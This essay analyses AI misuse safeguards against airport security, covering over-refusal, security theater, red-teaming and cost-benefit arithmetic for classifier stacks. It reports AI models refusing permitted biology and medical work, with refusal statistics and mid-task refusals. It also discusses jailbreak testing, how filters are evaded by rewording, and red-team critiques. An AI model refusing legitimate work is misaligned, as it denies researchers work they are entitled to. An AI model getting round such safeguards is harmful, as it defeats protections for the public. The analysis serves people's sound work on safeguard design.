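Anthropic has also described the 85 percent cut in two ways. In August, it described a cut in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, when it launched Fable 5.1, it described a cut in how often harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine triggered the safeguards. Both can be true only if professional research made up a tiny share of the original fallbacks, or if the rate for researchers fell by about as much. The second is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that researchers' requests would still be redirected. In either case, the figure is almost no help in estimating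 a working biologist's chance of getting an answer.

The September release also loosened the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic said Claude Code users could expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session. Part of that drop came from a rule change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. The change is welcome for defenders, but the drop doesn't mean the classifier became 60 percent more accurate. Penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) and searches for flaws in compiled programs still went to older models.

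LatchBio, which builds software for biological data, measured what Fable 5.1 would still do in 10,552 runs across the company's benchmarks. The model answered only 7 of 100 tasks in one drug-development benchmark and refused every long task. It also refused some human genome analyses with no obvious danger, such as how gene variants affect a patient's response to a drug. But it never refused work on model organisms such as mice and zebrafish, and it readily helped with statistical methods.

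Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started working, typically after it had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. At Fable's price of $50 per million output tokens, the wasted output costs about ten cents. The interruption to the scientist's analysis matters more, particularly if nobody notices it until the next morning.

LatchBio also found that the refusal rate depended on the software the model used to run commands. On one benchmark, the model refused 49.3 percent of tasks with one program and 16.8 percent with Claude Code. The biology was the same, so a large part of the difference must have come from something other than the danger of the question.

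Fable 5.2 doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, the bioinformatics writer Turner (2026) was impressed by a DNA-themed demonstration that the model built from a single prompt in November, but expected that anyone doing "real bio work" would probably hit a guardrail. This is one person's impression and wasn't measured.

### Over-refusal on other models

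Companies' models differ widely in how often they refuse biologists' questions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May, before Fable 5 came out, on the same 141 questions about protein design. The questions came in sets of three, with nearly identical wording and only the target changed: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a tightly regulated pathogen or toxin. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent.

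A high refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a careful model, so the study scores each model with Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on the most sensitive questions minus the rate on the harmless ones. A model that refuses 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second scores 0.8, while one that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions because it refused more harmless questions without getting better at spotting the sensitive ones.

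J weights a missed danger and a false alarm equally, which suits catastrophic risks poorly. A model also scores higher for refusing the sensitive questions, even though all 141 describe research that a legitimate laboratory might do. Nobody was trying to jailbreak the models, so any safety margin looks like pure waste, and Grok's good score here is compatible with its poor result in FAR.AI's tests.

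Refusals do more damage when a model runs a chain of tools. As Weidener and colleagues point out, one refusal ends the whole process. If a pipeline has 20 steps and each has an independent 2 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance that it never finishes is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 percent

A classifier whose false-alarm rate seems acceptable for a single request can still make an automated laboratory unreliable. A fallback would keep the pipeline running, but a weaker model would do some of the steps.

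A model can easily avoid false alarms by answering dangerous requests too. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), all 13 models compared answered at least 97 percent of 144 harmless biology questions, but ten of them refused no more than 35.9 percent of 398 high-risk requests. Muse Glimmer, however, refused 77.1 percent of the high-risk requests and still answered at least 97.7 percent of the harmless questions. So a model can do fairly well at both, at least when the harmless questions are clearly harmless and nobody disguises the high-risk requests.

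### What the blocked work might be worth

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much medical research or security work these false alarms prevent. The best available clue is the unrestricted model's performance. Designing proteins that bind to a chosen target is an early step in developing many drugs, and Anthropic says that nearly 50 percent of Mythos 5.1's designs worked across 12 targets. The typical rate is 10 to 15 percent, so a laboratory that wants ten working designs would have to test about 20 from Mythos 5.1, instead of the usual 67 to 100.

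The difference is the most a researcher without access could lose. The researcher still has Opus 5, which may do much better than the usual rate, and specialized tools from elsewhere. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to advertise its model's best results. Still, Fable's classifiers redirect this kind of work, so the losses could be large even if they block few sessions.

An appraisal that counts deaths from an attack should also count deaths from delayed cures. Suppose, for illustration, that a research program would eventually save 1,000 lives a year and the classifier delays it by a week. The delay would mean about 19 more deaths, a loss of $125 million at the $6.5 million per life that Stewart and Mueller use. Most blocked requests have nothing like this effect, but a few might, and nobody can tell which from a count of false positives.

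Cybersecurity has a similar problem, since someone asking how to exploit a flaw may need the answer to persuade a colleague to fix it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging each request on five things: how much it contributes to an attack, the risk of that attack, the technical skill involved, the benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users would ask for it. A blocklist of dangerous topics leaves out the last two. If thousands of defenders ask a question every day, blocking it hinders a lot of legitimate work, even if an attacker would also like the answer.

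### Queues and road deaths

Airport security imposes a comparable burden, and economists have had longer to study it. The costs in Stewart and Mueller's 2018 table are shares of budgets, so they leave out the time passengers spend in line. The US Department of Transportation publishes hourly values for travelers' time so that analysts can count it. At an illustrative $40 an hour, ten extra minutes for each of 700 million passengers a year comes to about $4.7 billion, nearly four times Stewart and Mueller's cost estimate for the body scanners.

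Small delays add up for AI users too. If a company's classifiers raise a million false alarms a day and each wastes two minutes of a user's time, the lost time is worth nearly $490 million a year at the same hourly value.

Some passengers respond to the inconvenience by not flying. The economists Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel*, used five years of passenger data to study two changes that Congress ordered after September 11. The federal takeover of passenger screening had little effect on passenger numbers, but the screening of all checked bags reduced them by about 6 percent overall and 9 percent at the 50 busiest airports. The economists looked for other explanations, such as changes in fares or flight schedules, and concluded that these didn't account for the drop.

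Driving is much more dangerous than flying. The three economists combined the drop in air passengers with their separate estimate of how much road deaths rose when people avoided planes after September 11. They concluded that baggage screening led to about 130 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2002. At $6.5 million per life, those deaths cost about $845 million.

The first half of this calculation is stronger than the second. People who stayed off planes in late 2001 were often afraid, and they may have driven longer distances than people who disliked waiting for their bags. Some people presumably canceled their trips and faced no extra danger. The early months of baggage screening were also probably the most disruptive, so it would be a mistake to multiply 130 deaths by the number of quarters since. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is quite uncertain.

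AI companies should worry about the same kind of switch. The people whose blood tests Fable 5 declined to interpret in June were still ill. Many would have been fine with the answer from Opus 4.8, but others may have gone to a less reliable model or a bad website. Any resulting harm would not appear in Anthropic's safety statistics.

### Holding back the whole model

A company can also protect the public by not releasing a model, but then every legitimate user goes without it. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

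This pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay and meant to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent after the announcement, so investors apparently didn't think caution would ruin the company. But the share price reflects what Anthropic's owners expect to earn and doesn't measure how waiting affects scientists and programmers. Neither does the revenue that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company has given up for its mission.

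Suppose a new model is worth $50 million a week more to its users than the old one, and building a precise classifier will take another eight weeks.

| Choice | Value that users lose in eight weeks |
|---|---|
| Hold the model back | $400 million |
| Release it with a broad filter that blocks 5 percent of its value | $20 million |
| Release it with a narrow filter that blocks 0.5 percent of its value | $2 million |

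The broad filter is better than the narrow one if it prevents over $18 million more in expected harm. For a $10 billion attack, it would have to lower the chance of an attack during those eight weeks by at least 0.18 percentage points. For a $5 trillion pandemic, 0.00036 points would be enough. Holding the model back is much harder to justify, because it has to prevent another $380 million of expected harm beyond what the broad filter prevents. That would require lowering the chance by a further 3.8 percentage points for the $10 billion attack, or 0.0076 points for the pandemic.

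The result depends heavily on the assumption that blocking 5 percent of sessions loses 5 percent of the value. The loss could be larger if, as Anthropic believes, AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine. If the broad filter blocks 30 percent of the model's value, it costs $120 million and has to lower the chance of the $10 billion attack by about 1.2 percentage points to beat the narrow filter.

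Holding back makes the most sense when even a strict classifier misses too much misuse. A company can fix false alarms by changing a threshold or retraining, but if skilled attackers can get past the classifier at any setting that leaves the product usable, making it stricter only hurts honest users. Amodei's remark about standards suggests that Anthropic thought it was in a similar position.

### Starting strict and loosening later

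The best reason to start strict is that a company can restore access it wrongly blocked but can't take back dangerous help. If Anthropic blocks too much in June, it can fix that with an update in August, but the update would be too late if it had already given somebody a working method for making a pathogen. A company also learns from real use which harmless requests it is blocking, and Anthropic gave this as one reason for keeping 30 days of data on Fable 5 traffic.

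Launching with strict safeguards may also have provided some protection. Anthropic said that an outside bounty program had found no universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though AISI had made progress toward one in a brief initial test. Nobody outside the company can say whether narrower classifiers would have done nearly as well.

Temporary restrictions tend to last, however. In June Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to join its trusted access program "in the coming weeks", but in September it still hoped to open enrollment soon to scientists more generally. Each new model is also more capable than the last, which gives the company a new reason to be strict just as it finishes loosening the old safeguards.

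Strict safeguards can also undermine the learning that is supposed to justify them, because the users with the most complaints are the most likely to leave, and the company then sees fewer of the requests it most needs for retraining. Those who stay learn to rename variables and avoid certain words. A biologist who does this to get ordinary work done will look to an account monitor a little like someone trying a jailbreak.

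The case for starting with strict safeguards is good in biology, where one missed case of misuse could be catastrophic. It is weaker for routine coding and elementary medical questions, where Fable 5's launch filter blocked a lot of work for little obvious benefit. Anthropic could make the safeguards fairer to users by publishing fallback rates for each profession, including people who have stopped using the model, and by having each emergency restriction expire on a set date unless the company gives evidence for renewing it.

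## When a safeguard is security theater

A safeguard that blocks a lot of legitimate work can still be worthwhile if it stops attacks. A harsher criticism is that a safeguard stops almost no attacks and exists mainly for show, which Bruce Schneier calls security theater. Rahmanan (2026), in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, quotes him as saying he invented the phrase specifically to describe the TSA.

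In the net-benefit formula, theater is a layer whose risk reduction is close to zero. A $20 million layer that removes only 0.01 percent of the risk of a $10 billion attack breaks even at 20 attacks a year. Theater is therefore worse than a layer that is merely poor value, such as air marshals, who remove some risk even on Stewart and Mueller's figures but cost far too much.

### Schneier's argument

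In *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), Schneier defined security theater as measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. His examples include guards who check photo IDs at office buildings, though nobody has explained how checking that a visitor has an ID improves security.

Schneier (2008) argues in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* that people accept security theater because they judge security mostly by feeling. Feeling usually matches reality when people see enough successes and failures to learn from and emotion doesn't get in the way. In Schneier's example, if a new burglar alarm doesn't work, crime figures will soon show it. But if a country had no terrorist attacks before or after it adopted a new security system, nobody can tell whether the system works.

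Officials also have a reason to choose measures that protect them from blame. Schneier's *CYA Security* ("cover your ass") describes how Boston police shut down parts of the city in 2007 over blinking signs that advertised a cartoon. The response cost more than $1 million. Schneier argues that nobody would have blamed the police for missing a bomb in an ordinary backpack, but ignoring a strange device with lights and wires could have ended careers. For the same reason, nobody wants to be the official who took a future terrorist off the no-fly list.

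Fear of blame also makes agencies guard against the previous plot, because that plot looks obvious in hindsight. Screeners began checking shoes after a man hid a bomb in his, and confiscating liquids after a plot to use liquid explosives. These measures help only if the next attacker uses the same method. Schneier would rather spend the money on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which work whatever method the attacker uses. The police who caught the liquid bombers in London would have caught them even if they had chosen a different explosive.

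In *TSA* (2015), John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, made a good case to Congress that there is no easy substitute for screening every passenger in some way. He pointed out that intelligence agencies had never heard of 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers, and that French police questioned the shoe bomber, Richard Reid, and still let him board.

AI companies have some of the same incentives. If a model helps someone carry out an attack, people will ask why the company didn't block it, but few will hear about a vaccine researcher who gave up on the model. But a company loses customers when it blocks too much, so it has a reason to correct itself that TSA lacks. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter within about two months of launch, while American travelers had to take off their shoes for 19 years.

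Guarding against the previous attack makes more sense for an AI company than for an airport. Repeating a bomb plot takes new people and a new bomb, but anybody can paste in a published jailbreak until the company fixes the vulnerability. The fix becomes security theater when the company presents it as protection against jailbreaks in general.

### When reassurance is worth paying for

Schneier thinks security theater can be justified when people are more afraid than the danger warrants. *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) describes a maternity ward where every newborn wore a radio tag that set off an alarm at the door. Strangers had abducted about 233 babies in the United States in 22 years, or one in 375,000 births, so the tags could prevent very little crime. But they were cheap, and they let frightened parents relax while a nurse took the baby away for tests.

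Schneier once defended the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after September 11. They couldn't have stopped an attack, but they may have persuaded nervous people to fly. If those people would otherwise have driven, the troops may have saved lives on the roads. A cost-benefit analysis can count this as a side benefit, separate from ΔR. By 2009, however, Schneier was citing the same troops as an example of what to avoid and arguing that leaders should reassure people by acting unafraid.

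Reassurance can also backfire. In *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, an account of one of his talks, an audience member objects that people may keep feeling safe after the danger has grown. This is a serious problem for AI, because each new model may be more dangerous than the last. Parents lose almost nothing by trusting a useless ankle tag, but a government that trusts a useless filter may put off defenses that would have worked, such as DNA screening.

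### What undercover testers got past the screeners

The best-known evidence against airport checkpoints comes from undercover tests. *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (Schneier, 2015) quotes an ABC News story reporting that testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners therefore caught about 4 percent. Even allowing for the small sample, their true detection rate was probably no higher than 12 percent.

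According to Roth, auditors with no special knowledge or training ran the 2015 TSA tests at eight airports, with consistent results. They found failures of technology, procedure and human judgment, and some layers of security were "simply missing". TSA's excuse for earlier test results doesn't fit these. In 2013, ABC News reports, the agency's head told Congress that the testers were "super terrorists" who knew exactly how the checkpoints worked.

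Techdirt's *TSA* quotes the agency's reply that the tests covered only one part of its defenses and that the system as a whole remained effective. Roth had told Congress it would be misleading to say the tests didn't reflect aviation security as a whole.

A system can work reasonably well even if its most expensive layer is close to theater. TSA has a point about the system as a whole, since removing checkpoints and document checks in Stewart and Mueller's 2018 model lowers the share of bombings that fail only from 93.1 to 89.6 percent. But that's a poor defense of the checkpoint itself. A layer's contribution is its catch rate multiplied by the share of plots that would get past everything else. If screeners catch 5 percent of bombs instead of the 25 percent that Stewart and Mueller assumed, the checkpoint contributes a fifth as much, and attacks would have to be five times as frequent for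 it to break even.

The screeners did somewhat better in the next round. Kerley and Cook report in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (2017) that a source put the failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80 percent. The unclassified summary of the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) confirms that testers found problems with the screeners, their equipment and their procedures, but gives no failure rate.

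No newer failure rate seems to be public. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) again reported weaknesses, but the details are secret. Roth himself thought TSA was right to classify such results, since a list of what gets through would help terrorists. But secrecy also prevents the public from learning whether the checkpoints have improved since 2017.

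TSA was also slow to act on its own tests. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), the agency's inspection office had submitted nine weaknesses for repair since 2015, and by September 2018 TSA had not formally resolved any of them. TSA took up to seven months to decide which office should start work.

### Shoes, liquids and lighters

TSA began requiring passengers to take off their shoes in 2006, more than four years after Reid's attempt. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the rule in July 2025, crediting new technology and several layers of screening, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). The change applied to every US airport at once, although Ali notes in *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening* (2025) that their equipment might differ.

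Seven weeks later, the inspector general sent Noem an urgent warning. *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that covert testers had found some body scanners "can't scan shoes", and that the inspector general thought the new policy had created a vulnerability.

CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department then restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. In March 2026 TSA still hadn't filed its required response. Duckworth's letter complicates this account a little, because it says TSA's acting head testified to having read the final report in November 2025 and agreeing with it.

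The warning is awkward for people who call the shoe rule theater, as Schneier still did in November 2026. If a body scanner can't see into shoes, X-raying them checked something the scanner missed. Even if the rule wasn't pure theater, it may have been poor value, since a bomber who knew about it could hide the explosive somewhere else. Creighton reports in *Security experts query airport terror threat spending* (2017) that Stewart and Mueller considered removing shoes and belts "extremely questionable" on cost-benefit grounds.

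The liquid limit lasted about as long. It dates from 2006, the year of the London plot, and restricts containers in hand luggage to 100 milliliters, or 3.4 ounces in the United States. Heathrow dropped it after installing scanners that take three-dimensional images of bags. Passengers there can now carry containers of up to two liters, according to Business Travel News Europe's *London Heathrow ends 100ml liquid limit on cabin bags*. Baker, in *The UK's airport liquid rules for 2026*, reports the same allowance at Edinburgh and Birmingham.

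The engineering institution IET puts the cost of Heathrow's upgrade at £1 billion. It also reports that at least 60 percent of the bags that failed screening there needed a hand search because passengers had left liquids in them. Staff who were supposed to be looking for bombs had been spending much of their time checking ordinary toiletries.

The United States still had the 3.4-ounce limit in September 2026, though CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* reports that officials were considering an exception for some trusted travelers. Both countries could be right, because the limit adds more security at an airport whose scanners can't identify liquids.

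The TSA has occasionally dropped a rule because the rule did little good. In 2007 it announced an end to its ban on many cigarette lighters, and its chief, Kip Hawley, called taking them away "security theater", according to a news report reproduced in Popik's *Security Theater*.

### Could a leaky checkpoint still deter attackers?

The main reply to the charge of theater is that a check can deter attacks without catching anyone. Schneier partly accepted this in 2008, writing that screeners don't have to be perfect because no terrorist will build a plot around smuggling a gun if there is a decent chance of arrest. But he thought a plot could rely on getting a gun past a checkpoint that fails 95 percent of the time.

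A little algebra shows what counts as a decent chance. Suppose a successful attack is worth G to the attacker, getting caught costs F, and the chance of getting caught is d. The attempt is worthwhile only if

(1 − d) × G > d × F, or d < G / (G + F)

A 25 percent chance of capture is enough to deter an attacker if getting caught is three times as bad for them as success is good. At the 20 percent implied by the 2017 tests, getting caught would have to be four times as bad, and at 5 percent, 19 times as bad.

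Deterrence depends on the odds attackers believe they face, so even an ineffective safeguard can deter people who don't know it's ineffective. Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation whom Rahmanan interviewed, sees some value in a little theater if there is a robust system behind it. Bluffing works much less well for AI companies, because anyone with an account can test a filter in a few seconds.

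A blocked request also barely hurts the attacker, so F is close to zero and the catch rate needed for deterrence is close to 100 percent. A classifier therefore deters very little unless a flag can lead to something worse than a refusal, such as a ban that is hard to get around or a report to the police.

Safeguards may force even attackers who go ahead to choose a worse plan. Roth says many of the September 11 hijackers were chosen because intelligence agencies didn't know them, so the plotters apparently passed over experienced people to avoid attention. The 2009 Christmas Day bomber carried a device with no metal in it that failed to bring down the plane. That would fit the theory that metal detectors push bombers toward less reliable devices, though one failed bomb is weak evidence.

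Price's best evidence for deterrence is from 1973, when the US government introduced universal screening of passengers and their bags. Hijackings of US airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. If the true rate had stayed at 26 a year and hijackings were independent, the chance of two or fewer would be about two in a billion. Hijackers imitate each other, so the real odds aren't that extreme, but luck is still a very poor explanation for such a large drop. Other things changed at the same time, though, and the drop doesn't show how much total harm fell, because Enders and Sandler found that terrorists switched to other kinds of attack.

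A quiet decade is much weaker evidence when attacks were already rare. Suppose a country would average one attack every 20 years without a new measure. The chance of a decade with no attacks is 61 percent if the measure is useless and 100 percent if it is perfect. A quiet decade is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with a perfect measure as with a useless one, which is weak evidence that the measure works.

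Better evidence would come from airports that adopted the same measure at different times, or from captured plotters who explained why they had abandoned a plan. AI companies could run an experiment on minor misuse such as spam. A company could show a warning to a random half of the accounts it flags, then count how many in each half keep trying. That would measure deterrence directly, though spammers' reactions are only a rough guide to how terrorists would react.

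### Red-teaming as theater

Red teams attack a safeguard to find out whether it is theater, but critics argue that red-teaming can itself be theater. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed companies' exercises and the research literature and found serious disagreement about what "red-teaming" meant. They accepted that companies might use it effectively in private, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on security theater. They proposed a list of questions to guide future exercises.

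The rapid rise of AI red-teaming helps explain the complaint. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) says that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few AI specialists without a military or cybersecurity background knew the term "red-teaming". Less than a year later, a hacker conference hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever held. The paper criticizes red teams for still focusing too narrowly on technical flaws in models and neglecting what cybersecurity has learned over decades. It describes red-teaming as useful but only a small part of what companies need to do.

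Microsoft practitioners defended red teaming in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), while acknowledging "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well it works. They recommend imitating real attacks on the finished product as well as running safety benchmarks on the model inside it. This partly addresses the critics' complaint, because a model may refuse every harmful request in laboratory tests while a bug in the product around it lets users bypass the safety check.

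The general charge of theater has become harder to sustain in 2026, because outsiders such as FAR.AI now publish which companies' models fail and how little it takes to break them. Tests that embarrass some of the companies are unlikely to be staged for their benefit. But a red team doesn't stop attacks, so its value depends on what the company fixes afterwards. TSA's nine unresolved weaknesses show how a real test can end up as theater. Anthropic did better, with a retrained classifier ready within three weeks of the Amazon researchers' discovery.

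### Four questions to ask about a layer

The airport record suggests four questions that can help separate theater from a layer that works.

- **Has somebody who knew about the layer tried to beat it?** The tester's skill matters when interpreting the answer. Failing against untrained auditors is damning, and passing against them proves little. It also matters who runs the test. GAO found that TSA couldn't ensure the quality of the tests that its security operations office ran on its own screeners.
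- **Does it stop anything that the other layers miss?** The shoe rule did better here than its critics expected, at least at airports with the wrong scanners.
- **Does anyone outside learn about its failures?** A company can publish failure rates without publishing the methods, and can wait until it has fixed the hole. At the very least, the people responsible for the repair have to know.
- **Could the organization remove it if it failed?** TSA dropped the lighter ban, but in Schneier's account officials rarely dare to withdraw a measure, because they would take the blame for the next attack.

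None of these questions settles whether a layer is worth its cost. A layer could pass all four and still be too expensive.

A keyword filter might block any request containing a word on a list of pathogens and toxins. Someone who knows about the filter can avoid those words, so it will usually fail the first question. It may still catch something when nobody is trying to evade it, as Yang's fixed rules did, so it could be useful against careless misusers. The company can easily check by recording matches without blocking them and looking at the ones the other layers let through. If a month of records contains 10,000 matches and the only ones the other layers missed came from students, the company should delete the filter, since keeping it because "we block dangerous words" sounds good to a regulator would be security theater.

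A classifier that outsiders have attacked does much better. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, its classifiers stopped most of the attacks that got past refusal training, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. However, Anthropic reported how far false alarms fell with its new biology classifier but not how many harmful requests the classifier misses. Test results also go out of date. If attackers have since developed better automated tools, a company that still advertises last year's score is offering reassurance it can no longer support. A classifier that works well against a lone amateur would also be close to theater if the company presented it as protection against a state.

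Account monitoring is a layer of protection and may work very well, but a **published count of bans** is not a layer and can't show whether the monitoring works. The count resembles the finds that TSA publicizes, such as a knife in a tube of toothpaste and a smoke grenade in a jar of peanut butter. Screeners were right to take those objects, but nobody knows whether any of the owners planned an attack. The share of planted test accounts that a company catches would be better evidence, if the company published it even in bad years.

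## A worked appraisal of a stack of safeguards

Suppose misuse of an unprotected AI model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. The company that runs the model can use refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring. Every input below is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic and doesn't describe a real company.

| Input | Assumed value |
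|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the loss, with no safeguards | 1% |
| Size of the loss | $100 billion |
| Attempts that refusals alone miss | 50% |
| Attempts that the classifier alone misses | 10% |
| Correlation between their misses (ρ) | 0.3 |
| Cost of monitoring | $40 million a year |
| Share of the remaining attempts that monitoring stops | 60% or 20% |
| The classifier's false alarms | 1 million a day, at $0.50 each |

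The example also assumes that refusal training costs nothing and that expected harm falls in proportion to the attempts stopped.

### Who gets the credit

By the joint-miss formula, the share of attempts that gets past both refusals and the classifier is

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 9.5 percent

The two layers together therefore cut the expected loss from $1 billion to $95 million. If the company adds refusals first, they save $500 million, and the classifier saves another $405 million. If it adds the classifier first, the classifier saves $900 million, and refusals save only another $5 million. The total is the same either way, but the savings attributed to refusals depend on which layer is added first.

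The reason is that the two layers mostly stop the same attempts:

| Attempts stopped by | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|
| Refusals only | $5 million |
| The classifier only | $405 million |
| Either one | $495 million |

A company thinking of dropping refusals should value them at $5 million, because the classifier would still catch everything else they catch. By the same logic, the classifier is worth $405 million. These values add up to $410 million of the $905 million, because the company loses the other $495 million only if it drops both.

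The Shapley value, which averages each safeguard's contribution over the two orders, gives refusals $252.5 million and the classifier $652.5 million. These add up to $905 million, so they might be a fair way to divide credit between two teams, but they are a bad guide to spending. A manager who relied on the $252.5 million figure might pay $100 million a year to keep refusals that prevent $5 million of harm.

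The correlation of 0.3 is close to 0.33, the highest possible at these miss rates. Overlap matters proportionally far more for refusals, the weaker layer. If the misses were independent, the contribution of refusals would rise from $5 million to $50 million, while the classifier's would rise from $405 million to $450 million.

The $5 million figure also assumes that the classifier is always running. If a software fault disabled it for a tenth of the year, refusals would be worth 0.9 × $5 million + 0.1 × $500 million, or $54.5 million, with $50 million of that coming from the time the classifier was down. Refusals would be worth much less as a backup if the classifier failed because of a jailbreak that also fooled the model.

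### Adding monitoring

The remaining expected loss is $95 million a year, so another layer cannot be worth more than that. Monitoring would cost $40 million. If it stops 60 percent of the remaining attempts, it saves $57 million and is worth adding. If it stops only 20 percent, it saves $19 million, which is less than it costs. It breaks even at about 42 percent.

Displacement can make monitoring cost more than it saves. If a third of the attackers it blocks succeed by other means, its saving falls from $57 million to $38 million, $2 million less than its cost. A fair appraisal has to apply the same discount to the older layers, which would cut the classifier's saving from $405 million to $270 million.

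### Charging for false alarms

A million false alarms a day at $0.50 each cost users $182.5 million a year. The classifier is still worth adding to refusals, with a net benefit of $222.5 million a year. But if the chance of an attack is 0.1 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the classifier prevents only $40.5 million of harm, for a net loss of $142 million. The classifier breaks even when the chance is about 0.45 percent a year, or one attack in 220 years.

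At $40 an hour, 45 seconds of a user's time is worth fifty cents. If each false alarm wastes two minutes, the classifier costs more than the $405 million it saves, even at the original 1 percent.

So far we have considered only whether each layer was worth adding when the company added it. Comparing whole stacks gives a different answer. In the table, we assume that monitoring stops 60 percent of whatever reaches it.

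| Safeguards | Expected harm | Cost of safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 million | $0 | $1,000 million |
| Refusals | $500 million | $0 | $500 million |
| Refusals and classifier | $95 million | $182.5 million | $277.5 million |
| Refusals and monitoring | $200 million | $40 million | $240 million |
| All three | $38 million | $222.5 million | $260.5 million |

The classifier was worth adding to refusals, and monitoring was worth adding to both. But the cheapest stack has no classifier, because once monitoring is in place, the classifier prevents only $162 million of harm, less than its false alarms cost. A company that approved each layer in turn without reassessing the earlier ones would miss this.

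Switching off the classifier on this evidence would be rash, though. A classifier slows attackers and gives reviewers leads, so monitoring would probably catch fewer people without it. If removing the classifier cut monitoring's catch rate from 60 percent to below about 56 percent, the full stack would be best again. The full stack would also be best if each false alarm cost less than 44 cents.

### Which inputs matter, and which are cheap to measure

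The next table changes one input at a time, with the classifier added to refusals and then monitoring added to both.

| Input | Assumed | What would reverse the result | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 1% | Classifier fails below 0.45% | Expert judgment |
| Size of the loss | $100 billion | Classifier fails below $45 billion | Expert judgment |
| Overlap of refusals and classifier | 0.3 | Nothing: the classifier pays at any possible overlap | Run the same attacks past each layer |
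| Number of false alarms | 1 million a day | Classifier fails above 2.2 million | Review a random sample of flags |
| Cost of each false alarm | $0.50 | Classifier fails above $1.11 | Time a sample of flagged users |
| Monitoring's catch rate | 60% | Monitoring fails below 42% | Plant test accounts |
| Blocked attackers who succeed elsewhere | None | Monitoring fails above 30%, classifier above 55% | Test rival models, then estimate how many attackers switch |

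The chance of an attack matters most and is the hardest to estimate. Forecasters' estimates of the chance of a human-caused epidemic differed by a factor of about 200. If estimates here varied as widely, the classifier's estimated savings would range from $2 million to $405 million a year.

The company can learn most of the other inputs for far less than it spends on the safeguards. Suppose it thinks monitoring is equally likely to stop 60 percent or 20 percent of the remaining attempts. Buying monitoring would then lose an average of $2 million a year, so the company should decline. If a test with planted accounts revealed the true rate, the company could buy monitoring only if the rate was 60 percent, for a net gain of $17 million a year. The chance of that result is 50 percent, so the company should be willing to pay up to $8.5 million for the test if the decision lasts one year.

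Better engineering can also make the decision depend less on the unknown chance of an attack. If the company cuts the classifier's false alarms by 90 percent, its break-even chance of attack falls from 0.45 to 0.045 percent a year. People who disagree about whether the actual chance is 0.1 or 1 percent could then agree to keep the classifier.

### A limited budget for safety

The calculation so far counts everyone's losses equally, but a company decides which safeguards to run, and it may care about only some of those losses. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a common model in which a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that reduce risk most for each unit of usefulness lost. Anyone who wants more safety can either invent measures that achieve the same reduction in risk with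 less loss of usefulness, or get the developer to accept a greater loss. Redwood mainly has risks from misaligned AI in mind, but the same reasoning applies to misuse.

Suppose the company in the example will give up at most $50 million a year. It can afford monitoring but not the classifier, which leaves $200 million of expected harm. A new classifier that catches as much misuse as the original, with a quarter of the false alarms, would cost about $46 million and reduce the expected harm to $95 million. With a budget of $222.5 million, the company could afford both the original classifier and monitoring, which would reduce the expected harm to $38 million.

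Redwood Research thinks the model fits two kinds of developer well. One shares the safety advocate's values but is in a hurry, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. The other cares less about the risk but will make concessions, up to a limit, to people such as valuable employees who might quit, and lets those people choose the measures. In both cases, somebody who understands the risk decides how to spend the budget.

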